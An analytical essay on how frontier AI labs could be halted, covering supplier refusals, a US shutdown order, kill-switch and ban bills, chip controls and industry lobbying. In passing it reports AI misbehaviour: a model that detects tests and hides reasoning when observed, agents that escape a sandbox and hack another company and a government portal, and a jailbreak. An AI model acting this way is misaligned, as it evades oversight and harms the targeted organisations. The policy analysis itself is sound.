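Fines and lawsuits give a lab a reason to stop, but in an emergency somebody may need to stop it regardless of its incentives. The lab's own managers could do this, as could the companies that supply its computing power, a government with emergency powers, or a legislature that bans the work.

| | The lab's own decision | A supplier's refusal | A government shutdown order | A legal pause or ban |
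|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides | The lab's executives | A chip company or cloud provider | A cabinet secretary or agency | Legislators, then a regulator |
| On what evidence | The lab's tests and logs | What the supplier can see from outside | An incident, or a suspected danger | A judgment that a whole class of systems is too dangerous |
| How fast it works | Within hours | Months for new chips, minutes for rented ones | Within hours of the order | Months or years to pass |
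| What it leaves running | Whatever the lab chooses, and its rivals | Chips already installed, and other suppliers' | The lab's other models, and perhaps its training runs | Probably most existing models, and labs abroad |
| How someone could abuse it | The lab takes credit for a delay it needed anyway, or ends it early | The supplier hurts a competitor | Officials punish a company they dislike | Companies already in the market keep out new ones |

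### The lab's own decision

A lab can stop its own work faster than anyone else can, because its staff control the work and don't have to prove anything first. They can also stop one project without stopping the others. When OpenAI held back its largest training run in August, people could still use ChatGPT. In *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*, Rodriguez (2026) likewise argues that a slowdown would stop labs from building more powerful models without taking away the ones people already have.

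The lab also judges the evidence, which may be poor. Rodriguez writes that testers found OpenAI's Astra model could tell about half the time that it was being tested. It also wrote down much less of its reasoning when told somebody was reading it. The testers told OpenAI they could not say whether Astra was safe, and OpenAI released it.

An inconclusive test doesn't prove that a model is dangerous, and a lab that waited for certainty might never release anything. But OpenAI gave itself the benefit of the doubt when it had a lot of money at stake. In September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both heading for potentially record-breaking stock market listings, according to The Times of Israel's *The problem with slowing down AI*. OpenAI said, however, that it would not go public in 2026 while it continued its safety work.

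### A supplier's refusal

In an interview Bloomberg published on 14 October 2026, Nvidia's Jensen Huang said he would stop supplying a customer that was building unsafe AI. "It's a hypothetical, but yes," he said (Dina, 2026, *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says he would cut off customers*). He said he would talk to the customer first, because Nvidia does not run other people's companies and its technology has many uses. He thought the current worry about AI was unjustified and proposed speeding up work on containment and monitoring. Nvidia is building a team to vet agents before customers deploy them.

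The offer went further than his September remark to Klein about refusing computing power to systems that no human had helped evaluate. But he did not explain what would count as unsafe or who at Nvidia would decide.

Refusing to sell a lab new chips works slowly, because the chips it already has keep running. Suppose a lab has 100,000 chips and expects another 100,000 over the next year. If Nvidia cancels the order, the lab cannot grow as planned, but it can still start a training run tomorrow or repeat the test that led to the July breach. A refusal could limit how powerful the lab's models become in a year or two, but it would not stop an agent that is already loose.

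The lab may not be Nvidia's customer. Huang told senators that Nvidia sells chips to computer makers, whose finished systems go to data centres and cloud providers, according to Business Today's *How Nvidia's AI chips are reaching China despite US export curbs*. To cut off a lab that rents computing power from a cloud provider, Nvidia would have to get the provider to cooperate, perhaps by threatening the provider's chip supply. Google and Amazon also design AI chips, so a lab that uses theirs has an alternative to Nvidia.

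A cloud provider has much more direct power. The lab's work runs on the provider's machines, so the provider can stop it within minutes by blocking the lab's accounts or disconnecting the machines. The contract determines when the provider may lawfully do this, and a lab that spends billions of dollars on computing can bargain for narrow terms. The lab can also spread its work over several providers. If one suspends it, the lab moves what it can to the others unless they suspend it too.

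Nvidia runs a cloud service, DGX Cloud, with hundreds of thousands of GPUs (the processors it sells for AI), according to Converge Digest. It could immediately suspend an unsafe customer of that service, but it can't do this to a customer who owns the chips.

As with Smith's emergency brake, a provider could use this power against a competitor, for example by finding a safety problem at a rival lab shortly before launching its own model. The lab might win a lawsuit over the contract, but a few months without computing power could cost it more than it recovered in damages.

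### What a supplier can see

A supplier that wants to refuse unsafe customers has to recognise them. Nvidia already screens buyers for the risk that they will pass restricted chips to China. Dina writes that in 2025 it drew up a list of approved buyers in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, and that the tighter checks left more than half its previous customers in the region unable to buy. So Nvidia can turn away many customers when it has to, but checking who owns a company doesn't show how well that company isolates its experiments.

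Nvidia's treatment of Megaspeed, a Singapore-based data centre company, is a more useful precedent. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that Nvidia's general counsel, Tim Teter, put Megaspeed on a no-sale list after Megaspeed blocked some inspections of shipments. Business Today adds that the problem was at one site, where Nvidia was not allowed to open boxes.

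Huang told the senators that Nvidia had found no proof of smuggling by Megaspeed. Nvidia had stopped supplying a customer because the customer wouldn't allow a proper inspection. A supplier could apply the same rule to safety by refusing to sell to any lab that didn't allow outside evaluation. This would be much easier to apply than a rule against "unsafe AI", since the supplier would not have to judge the lab's model.

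Nvidia has also developed monitoring software called Fleet Intelligence. A customer installs a small program that sends readings from its chips to an online dashboard. According to Converge Digest, the readings cover power, temperature and networking, and on Nvidia's newer chips the service can check whether someone has tampered with the firmware, the built-in software that controls the chip. TechSpot reports that the service can pinpoint each GPU's location. The program only reads data, and Nvidia says it cannot change a chip's configuration.

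Huang said in his opening statement to the Senate that the software would "help detect and prevent chip smuggling", according to Global Times (2026), a Chinese state newspaper. It should help honest customers who want to know where their equipment is, but a smuggler can choose not to install it.

The software would also be of limited use against a reckless lab. A supplier with access to the readings might notice a very large job and perhaps guess whether the lab was training a model or answering users, but it could not see what an agent was trying to do. The July breach would probably have looked like a normal test, since hacking another company doesn't use an unusual amount of electricity.

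### The order of 12 June

The US government has already stopped a frontier model, and did it within hours. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says the company received the directive at 5:21 p.m. on 12 June. The directive barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic employees, from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, wherever they lived. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for everyone, while its other models stayed available. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this the first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model.

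By Anthropic's account, officials acted quickly on weak evidence. The letter gave no details, and officials had described only a possible "jailbreak", a way around the model's safeguards. Anthropic says this amounted to asking Fable 5 to read a particular set of program files and fix the flaws, which other public models could also do. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases.

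American Companies, a little-known business site, reports that Amazon researchers had documented the technique before the order. If so, the evidence against Anthropic's best model came from a company that is its supplier, investor and competitor. Amazon may have had good reasons, since a supplier that finds a flaw should report it. But a supplier with no means of stopping a lab itself could still do so by persuading the government to act.

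The Commerce Department withdrew the controls about two and a half weeks later. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the government had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with US interests, Fortune (2026) reports. By then Anthropic had a new filter that blocked the technique in more than 99% of its tests, according to American Companies, but the models did not yet have a date for returning to the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

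In *Why I'm Happy the Government BANNED Claude Fable*, Liron Shapira, who presents the YouTube channel Doom Debates and wants AI development to stop, thought the reasoning behind the order "boneheaded" but welcomed the proof that a government could act. Prakash Narayanan, one of his interviewers, agreed that the precedent was welcome but worried that such unstructured regulation looked "selective and vengeful almost". Anthropic asked for a statute that would let the government block unsafe releases through a transparent process based on technical facts.

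### The AI Kill Switch Act

Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced a bill to require a kill switch on 23 July. They complain that the Commerce Department had to use an export law "awkwardly" in June, and say their bill addresses both that episode and the Hugging Face breach (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026).

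The text, in U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), sets up the following procedure:

1. Coverage. The bill covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million of computing power at US cloud prices. A company has duties if it operates such a system, offers it to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. The secretary of homeland security would update these definitions every year.
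2. Readiness. The company must be able to stop the system from answering requests, cut off all users or particular ones, and shut it down.
3. Reporting. It must tell the secretary about a "covered incident" within 15 days of becoming aware of it.
4. The order. If the secretary finds that a covered incident has occurred, after consulting the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, he or she can order anything from a partial restriction to a full shutdown. The response has to be proportionate.
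5. Appeal. The company has 48 hours to ask the secretary to reconsider, but must obey in the meantime. If the secretary doesn't reply within five days, the answer is no. The company can also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days of the order.

An incident is covered if a system does something its developer or operator did not intend and causes ten deaths or $100 million in damage. It is also covered if the system resists a lawful shutdown, hides an action from a monitor, or pursues a goal that nobody intended, even if no one is hurt.

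But an incident counts only if it happens "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". As Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out, this could exclude the Hugging Face breach, because it began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. The government could reply that the agents left the test when they left the sandbox. The bill's definition of red-teaming supports that reply by requiring a "controlled environment", but OpenAI could still argue that the breach fell under "other structured testing".

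The bill may not cover the June episode either. The secretary has to find that an incident has occurred, and a user who tricks a model into finding software flaws may not have caused one. A model in its first year might not be covered at all. If "such technology" means the individual model, Fable 5 would not have met the revenue test at launch, because it had earned nothing in the previous calendar year. The sponsors could fix this by counting revenue from all of a company's models.

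The Medicare break-in would fit better. An OpenAI agent hacked a government portal while doing research, not during a test. If the agent's model met the bill's cost and revenue criteria, OpenAI would have had to report the incident to the US government within 15 days of discovering it. The bill would not have required OpenAI to tell Australia, which it took 30 days to do.

The bill could bind cloud companies as well as labs. A provider that earns $500 million a year from selling access to another company's model appears to meet the definition, since it operates a system containing the model and offers it to customers. That would give Microsoft or Amazon a duty similar to the second brake Smith has called for. It is unclear whether the bill would let the government halt a training run, because three of the four abilities a company must maintain concern a model already in use. The fourth is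 to "shut down such technology", and lawyers could dispute whether that includes the next version while it is still being trained.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day. A company that just meets the revenue test earns about $1.4 million a day from its model, so the maximum fine would be about 14 times that and hard to survive. For a company that earns $50 billion a year, or about $137 million a day, the fine would be roughly a seventh of revenue, and an executive might be tempted to pay it rather than comply. The attorney general could then ask a court to force compliance.

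Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, doubts that the government could use the power quickly enough to stop a cyberattack. In Reason's *'AI Kill Switch Act' Won't Stop Rogue AI* (2026), he says officials are "far more likely" to misuse it, and that companies may treat the legal minimum as all the safety they need. His doubt about speed is reasonable for an attack that lasts minutes, but the July agents were active for about three days, which might have been long enough for an order if anyone in government had known about them.

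The power could also be misused, because some covered incidents are minor and a model could be offline for weeks before a judge looked at the case. But the bill requires proportionality and would make the secretary report each order to Congress, two safeguards that the June directive lacked.

By 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu hoped to pass it before the congressional term ended on 3 January, and his party had just elected him to its fourth-highest post in the House. MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option* reports that Brett Guthrie, a Kentucky Republican, also supports a kill switch. Lieu's office named advocacy groups as supporters, but no chip or cloud companies.

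The FRONTIER Act, a rival bill, would go further by letting the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's *development* of AI if its actions posed an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). The secretary could act before an incident, which is better for prevention but requires a forecast that the lab will probably dispute.

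### A legal pause or ban

Lieu and Guthrie both oppose slowing AI development. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, by contrast, announced their Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September and unveiled the legislation on 23 September. It would permanently prohibit superintelligence and pause other advanced AI development until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence had written safety rules. After that, advanced systems would need federal approval before release, according to the Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

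Sen. Sanders's proposed ban on superintelligent AI carries the harshest penalties in the debate. A court could dissolve a company that broke the ban, and individuals could face up to 20 years in prison, similar to the penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that the department would supervise the destruction of any superintelligence it found.

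Penalties like these require a clear definition, but the sponsors' descriptions of it vary. The summary that MeriTalk quotes covers systems that "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks. The sponsors' press release, reproduced in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, covers only systems that exceed human performance across most domains. Some people would say today's best models already meet the first definition, but few would say they meet the second.

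In the press release that Orlando Advocate reproduces, Sanders compares AI development to a car speeding towards a cliff, and argues that the driver should brake hard instead of merely slowing down. He does not trust a handful of chief executives to write their own rules. His office points out that the labs have said they would pause if their technology became too hard to control, but says that none has taken meaningful steps to back this up. That claim goes too far, because OpenAI did pause some training in August, though only briefly. Some lab employees support the bill. Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, said that superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that "we shouldn't be playing such games".

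Irreplaceable, an advocacy group, wants to halt all frontier AI development. In the first week of December, it launched a campaign modelled on the 1980s nuclear freeze movement, with a budget of at least $1 million. Its director, Phil Aroneanu, told the Associated Press, in an article republished by CityNews, that a pause would give a slow Congress time to write good laws. This reason is more modest than Sanders's, because someone can accept it without believing that superintelligence should never exist. But if the pause lasts until Congress is ready, it could be very long.

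Critics expect other countries to keep developing AI. "China's not going to stop," Guthrie said. The Washington Free Beacon's *The Perils of Pausing AI* argues that treaties won't help, because four more countries have acquired nuclear weapons since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty began with five. It credits American protection of allies with most of the restraint other countries have shown. But four is a small number for more than half a century, and countries that rely on American protection could still find a treaty useful for checking on one another.

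The suppliers have mostly responded by rejecting regulation or a halt in general. Twelve days after Sanders announced the ban, Huang said at Dreamforce that market forces were already enough to keep AI products safe, according to Wallstreetcn's *黄仁勋：AI安全无需新立法，市场力量已足够* (2026). Nadella and Hassabis support a slower pace, a much weaker measure than a ban.

A separate bill by Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez threatens suppliers more than a ban on superintelligence would. The Washington Free Beacon reports that it would outlaw building more AI computing power in the United States, along with related exports. A ban on superintelligence might still let Nvidia sell chips for running approved models, but this bill would remove much of the American demand for new chips.

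A group of researchers has proposed a pause that works through the supply chain without ending chip sales. Mint's *Pressing pause on the race to develop frontier AI isn't impossible*, written by some of its members, describes a "hardwired pause":

1. Governments stop the production of chips that can train frontier models.
2. Factories make chips that can run approved models but are impractical for training. Some would have a model's parameters built permanently into the circuits.
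3. As these become available, governments phase out the training chips that data centres already have.

The third step addresses the weakness of Huang's offer, which does not cover installed chips. The researchers think cheating would be hard, because training a model well beyond the current frontier would take hundreds of thousands of chips for months or years. Cheating would also be hard to hide in the supply chain. A single Dutch company, ASML, sells the most advanced machines for printing chips, and it depends on mirrors from one German firm.

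They think such a pause could last a decade or more, depending on how quickly training becomes more efficient. If a lab learned to train the same model with a tenth of the chips, it would need to hide only a tenth as many. The plan would also require the main governments to agree and somebody to pay for replacing a vast amount of equipment, much of it Nvidia's.

### Controls built into chips

If governments could switch off installed chips remotely, they would not have to collect or replace them. Slashdot's *Nvidia Rejects US Demand For Backdoors in AI Chips* reports that the Chip Security Act, introduced by a bipartisan group in Congress in May 2025, would require tracking technology for chips and leaves room for stronger measures later, including remote kill switches. Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber Jr., responded by rejecting backdoors and kill switches in an August 2025 post,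 *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*.

Reber's main argument is that any switch that lets an official disable a chip is also a security risk, because it gives hackers something to look for. Nvidia's GPUs are in medical scanners and air-traffic radar systems as well as AI data centres, so a stolen key could do great damage. He cites the Clipper Chip, a 1993 US government project that built official access into encryption hardware. Researchers found serious flaws in it, and people lost confidence in systems that might contain a back door. He also compares a hardware switch to a car dealer keeping a remote control for the parking brake.

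The risk of a break-in is a good argument against building a universal off switch into every chip, but a much weaker one against verifying where a chip is, because a hacker who breaks into a location service learns where the chips are but can't turn them off. One way to verify location is to measure how long a chip takes to answer a trusted server. A signal travels about 200 kilometres per millisecond in optical fibre, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds (five each way) can't be more than 1,000 kilometres away. If the server were in Singapore, a chip that was supposed to be there but was actually in Beijing would fail this test.

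Knowing a chip's location helps against smuggling but reveals little about safety. A Chinese developer can rent a chip that stays in Malaysia, and a lab in California can run a dangerous experiment on chips that are where they are supposed to be. To enforce a pause, inspectors would need to verify how chips are used, for example whether a group of them is training a large new model. That would require more data from inside the data centre, which labs would want to protect as a trade secret.

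Reber accepts software that a customer chooses to install and controls. Fleet Intelligence fits that description, and Tom's Hardware notes that it also responds to political demands in Washington to curb smuggling. But an optional program can't enforce anything against an unwilling customer. Congress could require monitoring without requiring a kill switch, but the customer would then no longer be in control, and Nvidia would have to decide whether it objects to compulsory monitoring or only to kill switches.

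Huang's offer to cut off unsafe customers is consistent with Nvidia's opposition to switches in installed chips. Nvidia can refuse to sell a customer more chips without being able to disable the ones it has already sold, and the customer knows about the refusal, whereas a hidden switch could surprise anyone. But a refusal wouldn't stop a lab from using the chips it already has, so Nvidia can't oppose switches and also present its refusal as an emergency measure. If Huang wanted the offer to work in an emergency, he could start with DGX Cloud, where Nvidia could write safety conditions into its contracts and suspend a lab that broke them, without altering any chips.

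## Lobbying, legislation and commercial interest

Since 2024, suppliers have several times had to decide whether to support a bill, seek changes, oppose it or stay out. Meta's actions have largely matched Zuckerberg's public statements on regulation. Google and Microsoft now ask for binding rules, but they have been less supportive when such rules had a chance of passing.

### SB 1047

California's SB 1047 would have required developers of the most expensive AI models to test whether those models could enable disasters such as mass-casualty attacks (The Markup, *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill*, 2024). Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in September 2024.

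The bill would also have required cloud companies to collect identifying information about prospective customers and assess whether those customers meant to use the companies' computers for a covered model.

Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill* reports that an official analysis of the bill listed IBM as fully opposed, Google as opposed unless amended and Meta as having "concerns". Google wrote to lawmakers that the bill would make California "one of the world's least favorable jurisdictions" for AI. Meta's deputy chief privacy officer objected in a letter that it would "rely on standards that do not exist" (quoted in European Audiovisual Observatory, 2024). Microsoft also sent a long letter, but one of its lobbyists told The Nation (2024) that the company was officially neutral and preferred a national law.

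Microsoft's neutrality on the California bill was a modest response, given that its president, Brad Smith, had called for licences and safety brakes a year earlier. The company's preference for a national law was consistent with his call for a federal agency. But Congress was not close to passing one, and the California bill would have required developers to be able to shut down their models, a measure similar to the safety brakes Smith had wanted.

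Trade associations did much of the lobbying against SB 1047. More than a dozen, including TechNet and the Computer and Communications Industry Association, signed the California Chamber of Commerce's *Request for Veto* (2024). They argued that existing law already held bad actors to account, and that the bill would make a developer liable for harm from models that others had built on top of its own. They compared this to holding an engine designer liable for any dangerous car that someone later builds around the engine. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), in its *Newsom Letter SB 1047*, called the requirements "premature". These groups made both of Huang's 2026 arguments in Sacramento two years earlier.

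The engine comparison is a fair objection on behalf of open-weight developers, who cannot control what other people do with their models. It does not apply to cases like the July breach, where the developer was running the agents itself.

The associations also called the checks on cloud customers intrusive and unreasonable. Nvidia has since had to screen its buyers much more closely to keep chips out of China, so suppliers can evidently do some of this checking. Still, identifying a customer takes much less guesswork than predicting what it will train.

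An association's letter is weak evidence of what any one member thinks. Anthropic belonged to TechNet while TechNet was opposing SB 1047, yet it told Newsom that the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, Pluribus News reports. Chamber of Progress signed a separate veto request, NetChoice's *SB 1047 Joint Veto Letter to Newsom* (2024), but it says in its National Law Review profile that its corporate partners have no vote on its positions. The copyright blogger Currier quotes a press report that Nvidia helps to fund the group, but that doesn't show that Nvidia opposed the bill. Google and Amazon would find it harder to distance themselves from TechNet's position, because each has a senior executive on TechNet's executive council.

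### SB 53

California tried again in 2025 with SB 53, which requires large frontier developers to publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious incidents to the state. Senator Wiener's office described it as writing the labs' voluntary commitments into law. The bill is therefore a useful test of whether a company is sincere about those commitments, because one that already keeps them and means to continue loses little except the freedom to stop.

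*SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of the bill, lists who had registered a position. Anthropic was in favour. No large chip or cloud company is listed in its own name on either side. Chamber of Progress and the Consumer Technology Association opposed the bill, while TechNet, the California Chamber of Commerce and the Computer and Communications Industry Association opposed it unless amended.

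Companies still lobbied without registering. GovTech counts Meta and OpenAI among the most vocal opponents. Transformer's *California's latest AI safety bill might stand a chance* reports that the industry made most of its complaints privately, in the office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener.

The lobbying worked. To meet the opponents' concerns, legislators made these changes among others:

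- They removed independent audits, which would have begun in 2030.
- They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million.
- They raised the revenue at which a developer counts as "large" from $100 million a year to $500 million.
- They limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm.

The last change may matter most. The amended text requires a developer to report a loss of control if it causes death or bodily injury, and to report harm from a "catastrophic risk", defined as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or over $1 billion in damage. The Hugging Face breach fell far below both thresholds. Developers must also report a model that deceives them to get around their controls, but only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. OpenAI could plausibly have argued that it had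 nothing to report.

TechNet and its two partners still thought the amended penalty was too harsh for what might be a paperwork error. A $1 million penalty is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the "large" category and 0.002% for a company with $50 billion in revenue.

Their better objection was that a law should depend on how dangerous a model is, not on how much its developer earns, because a small company can also build a powerful model. They cited the Chinese developer DeepSeek as an example, and Newsom's panel of experts had given the same warning. But in 2024 associations had complained that SB 1047 would hurt start-ups. A law that ignored revenue would reach more start-ups, so a legislature would struggle to address both complaints.

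### New York, Europe and preemption

New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to keep a safety plan and report serious incidents. The version that both houses passed in 2025 gave developers 72 hours to report, compared with 15 days in California, and set fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. New York finalised the Act in 2026 and it takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Mondaq's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act For Frontier AI Models*.

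A lab that faces two deadlines for reporting the same incident can meet the shorter one everywhere, so the difference is only a nuisance. Fifty different state definitions of an incident would be a real burden, and this is the best argument for a single national rule.

In the European Union, a developer that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI commits to writing a safety framework and documenting its models, though not to publishing either in full. Transformer reports that most frontier companies had signed by September 2025 but Meta had not. Meta's refusal fits Zuckerberg's view that each lab should decide for itself. After OpenAI signed, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, asked Newsom to treat companies as complying with California's requirements if they had joined the European code or made a safety agreement with a US agency.

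Preemption means that a federal law displaces state laws on the same subject. It imposes no safety duty on a lab by itself, so its effect depends on what Congress puts in place of the state laws:

| | A lab's duty if federal law allows 15 days to report and New York allows 72 hours |
|---|---|
| Congress displaces all state rules | 15 days |
| Congress displaces only weaker state rules | 72 hours in New York, 15 days elsewhere |
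| Congress displaces state rules and sets none | No duty to report |

In 2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws without a national safety law to replace them. The Senate Commerce Committee's *List of Supporting Organizations* appears to record that proposal's supporters, and it includes Google and Meta but not Amazon or Microsoft. If so, Google was willing to give up the state rules before there was a federal one. Hassabis proposed a federal standards body a year later, and Google may have changed its mind after seeing what newer models could do. One test of how firmly Google supports binding rules is whether it would again accept preemption of state laws with no federal rules to replace them.

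The White House published a framework in March 2026 that asks Congress for uniform national rules and covers preemption, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia Reportedly Builds Washington Influence With New PAC As AI Regulations Loom* (2026). Representative Trahan's rewritten FRONTIER Act would instead displace only state laws less strict than the federal one, Lau and colleagues write. A supplier that mainly wants one set of rules would therefore prefer the White House's version. Trahan's bill would give a supplier no reason to worry if it mainly wants strict rules.

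### Political spending

Nvidia declared $2.15 million in federal lobbying spending for July to September 2026, its first quarter above $2 million. Anthropic declared $2.11 million and OpenAI $1.53 million, which were also records. These total $5.79 million, but the watchdog Project On Government Oversight put the total at about $7.5 million. Infobae's *OpenAI, Anthropic y Nvidia gastaron USD 7,5 millones en lobby en Washington* (2026) attributes the gap to the companies' different accounting methods, which also make the companies hard to compare.

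Nvidia's lobbying spending grew from $640,000 in 2024 to about $6 million in 2025, by Infobae's figures, but it is still small relative to the company's revenue. Nvidia takes in about $880,000 a minute, so a record quarter of lobbying cost it less than three minutes' revenue. Its $25 million donation to Trump's White House ballroom, mentioned in KIOS's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang testifies to Senate committee* (2026), was nearly twelve times what it spent on lobbying that quarter. Lobbying totals don't include the donation, though nobody has shown that it bought Nvidia a particular decision.

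Spending also reveals little about what a company wants. Microsoft has spent at least $2 million on lobbying every quarter since 2021 and Google regularly spends more than $3 million, according to UA.News' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia spent record sums on lobbying in the US* (2026). Both now favour some binding rules. Nvidia listed export controls, competition policy and "responsible AI design" in its filing, but a company can list a topic without disclosing which side it took, as Exame's *OpenAI, Anthropic e Nvidia batem recordes de gastos com lobby nos EUA* (2026) points out.

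OpenAI's filing is more informative because it lists antitrust protection for companies that share information. This gives some support to Huang's complaint that labs want legal favours, though permission to share information is a much smaller favour than permission to slow down together.

Meta's election funding is more clearly tied to AI regulation than Nvidia's. In 2025 Meta set up a super PAC in California, a committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections if it works independently of the candidates. The publication Transformer describes the super PAC's purpose as discouraging AI regulation. Nvidia registered a more ordinary committee in 2026. Its employees can each give up to $5,000 a year for the committee to distribute to candidates of both parties.

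### What each company stands to gain or lose

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, of which $107.6 billion (92.9%) came from data centres. If data-centre sales fell by a tenth, Nvidia would lose about $10.8 billion in quarterly revenue, more than it takes in from everything else it sells.

Nvidia has also committed to buying parts and manufacturing capacity before it knows what demand will be. These commitments rose from $279 billion to $390 billion in three months, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). More than half of Nvidia's revenue comes from the largest cloud companies, which buy chips partly to serve frontier labs. A long slowdown in training could therefore leave Nvidia paying for components it no longer needs.

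Nvidia also has a smaller commercial interest in favour of regulation. Dina describes containment, the work of Nvidia's new agent-vetting team, as "a product line". The reasoning is that businesses will use more agents once they trust them, and more agents need more chips. Nvidia has also offered $250 million worth of computing power for research on the safety of agents in Britain. A law that made containment checks compulsory would bring the containment business customers, but Huang has not asked for one.

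Microsoft's stake in OpenAI and Amazon's stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic could lose value under strict rules, but both companies could easily afford to comply. If evaluations and incident reports cost a developer $50 million a year, a lab with $500 million in revenue would spend a tenth of it on compliance. The same sum is about 0.02% of the $220 billion Amazon planned to invest in 2026.

| Company | Could gain from binding rules | Could lose |
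|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | More demand for testing and containment | Chip sales, if training slows; freedom to publish open-weight models |
| Microsoft | Sales of software that controls agents; an advantage over smaller developers | Value of its investment in OpenAI; speed in releasing its own models |
| Amazon | Fewer sudden withdrawals of models it resells; an advantage over smaller clouds | Value of its investments in two labs; demand for its new data centres |
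| Google | Slower rivals, some of which have no cloud business to fall back on | Time before each Gemini launch; cloud revenue from other labs |
| Meta | A limit on labs that are ahead of it | Freedom to publish open-weight models and choose its own launch dates |

### Two accusations of self-interest

Huang told Axios in July that some companies hoped for regulations "to their advantage", which is partly right. Nvidia's critics are also partly right when they accuse the company of opposing whatever would slow chip sales.

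In a letter supporting SB 53, Anthropic said that it and many other labs already followed the practices the bill required. It wanted the law to create "a level playing field", so that competitors could not gain by cutting back on safety. Such a law places very little burden on Anthropic, as Huang would expect. But Anthropic also praised the exemption for smaller companies, which would be unusual for a firm trying to keep newcomers out. The associations that opposed the bill objected that it exempted small developers.

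Nvidia's commercial interests explain very well why it opposes pacing, and probably why it worked, successfully, to resume some chip sales to China. They explain much less well why it opposes a law on incident reports, because a lab that must report a break-in within 15 days will buy as many chips as before. Huang may oppose such a law because he thinks it useless, or because he fears stricter ones would follow.

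The accusation is also hard to reconcile with Nvidia's support for a law against renting restricted chips to Chinese developers, since the companies that rent out those chips have to buy them first. However, Nvidia backed the law only after the Commerce Department had imposed a similar rule, so its support cost it little. Mint's *Nvidia Q3 results FY27* (2026) reports that Nvidia's forecast already assumed no revenue from data-centre computing products sold to China.

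A commercial motive doesn't make an argument wrong. Huang's chip sales don't affect whether he is right that courts will make careless labs pay, and Microsoft's sales of software for monitoring agents don't weaken Smith's case for telling victims about break-ins. Motive matters when people have to rely on company claims they can't check, such as how well a lab's sandbox works or how much a rule would cost.

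It also affects how much to learn from a company's support for a rule. Suppose you think there is a 50% chance that a proposed audit law would work, and a company that knows more than you do endorses it. The probabilities here are invented:

- If the law is cheap for the company, it might endorse a law that works 90% of the time and a useless one 80% of the time. Its endorsement should raise your estimate only from 50% to about 53% (0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.8)).
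- If the law is expensive for the company, it might endorse a law that works 40% of the time and a useless one 10% of the time. Its endorsement should raise your estimate to 80% (0.4 ÷ (0.4 + 0.1)).

The best evidence of sincerity would be support for a rule that costs the supporter money. Nvidia could provide it by backing a legal limit on the pace of training, and Microsoft could do so by accepting an evaluator with the power to delay its models. The closest examples so far are Hassabis's proposed 30-day review and Amodei's proposal to let the government block releases, each of which would bind its author's company. A harder test will come if Congress takes up a bill with such a clause and the companies' lobbyists have to decide whether to support it.

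### The chip-smuggling hearings

Congress questioned Huang in early December about how restricted Nvidia chips had reached China. Senator Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, connected the issue to AI safety, saying Huang's conduct showed "exactly why he cannot be trusted" and why Congress had to pass laws, CityNews reports. The committee's Republican chairman, Tim Scott, also asked whether companies could be trusted with the country's most sensitive technology "without perpetual oversight", according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

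Huang denied that Nvidia had sold restricted chips to buyers who, it believed, were passing them on to China or would do so later. He accepted that smuggling was happening, according to The Straits Times' *Takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's grilling by US senators*. KIOS reports that the Justice Department has subpoenaed the company as part of its smuggling investigations, but that a person familiar with the matter told NPR that Nvidia is cooperating and that investigators do not regard it as a target.

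His answer depends heavily on the word "believed". A seller that doesn't look closely at its customers can honestly believe many of them are legitimate, and it earns more by not looking. Brian Mast, the Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, said after hearing Nvidia's general counsel that the company had probably had the controls of a video-game chip maker. A lab that trusts a sandbox it has never thoroughly checked is in a similar position. To that extent the hearings support Warren, because they show how a company can fall short without anyone there deciding to break a rule.

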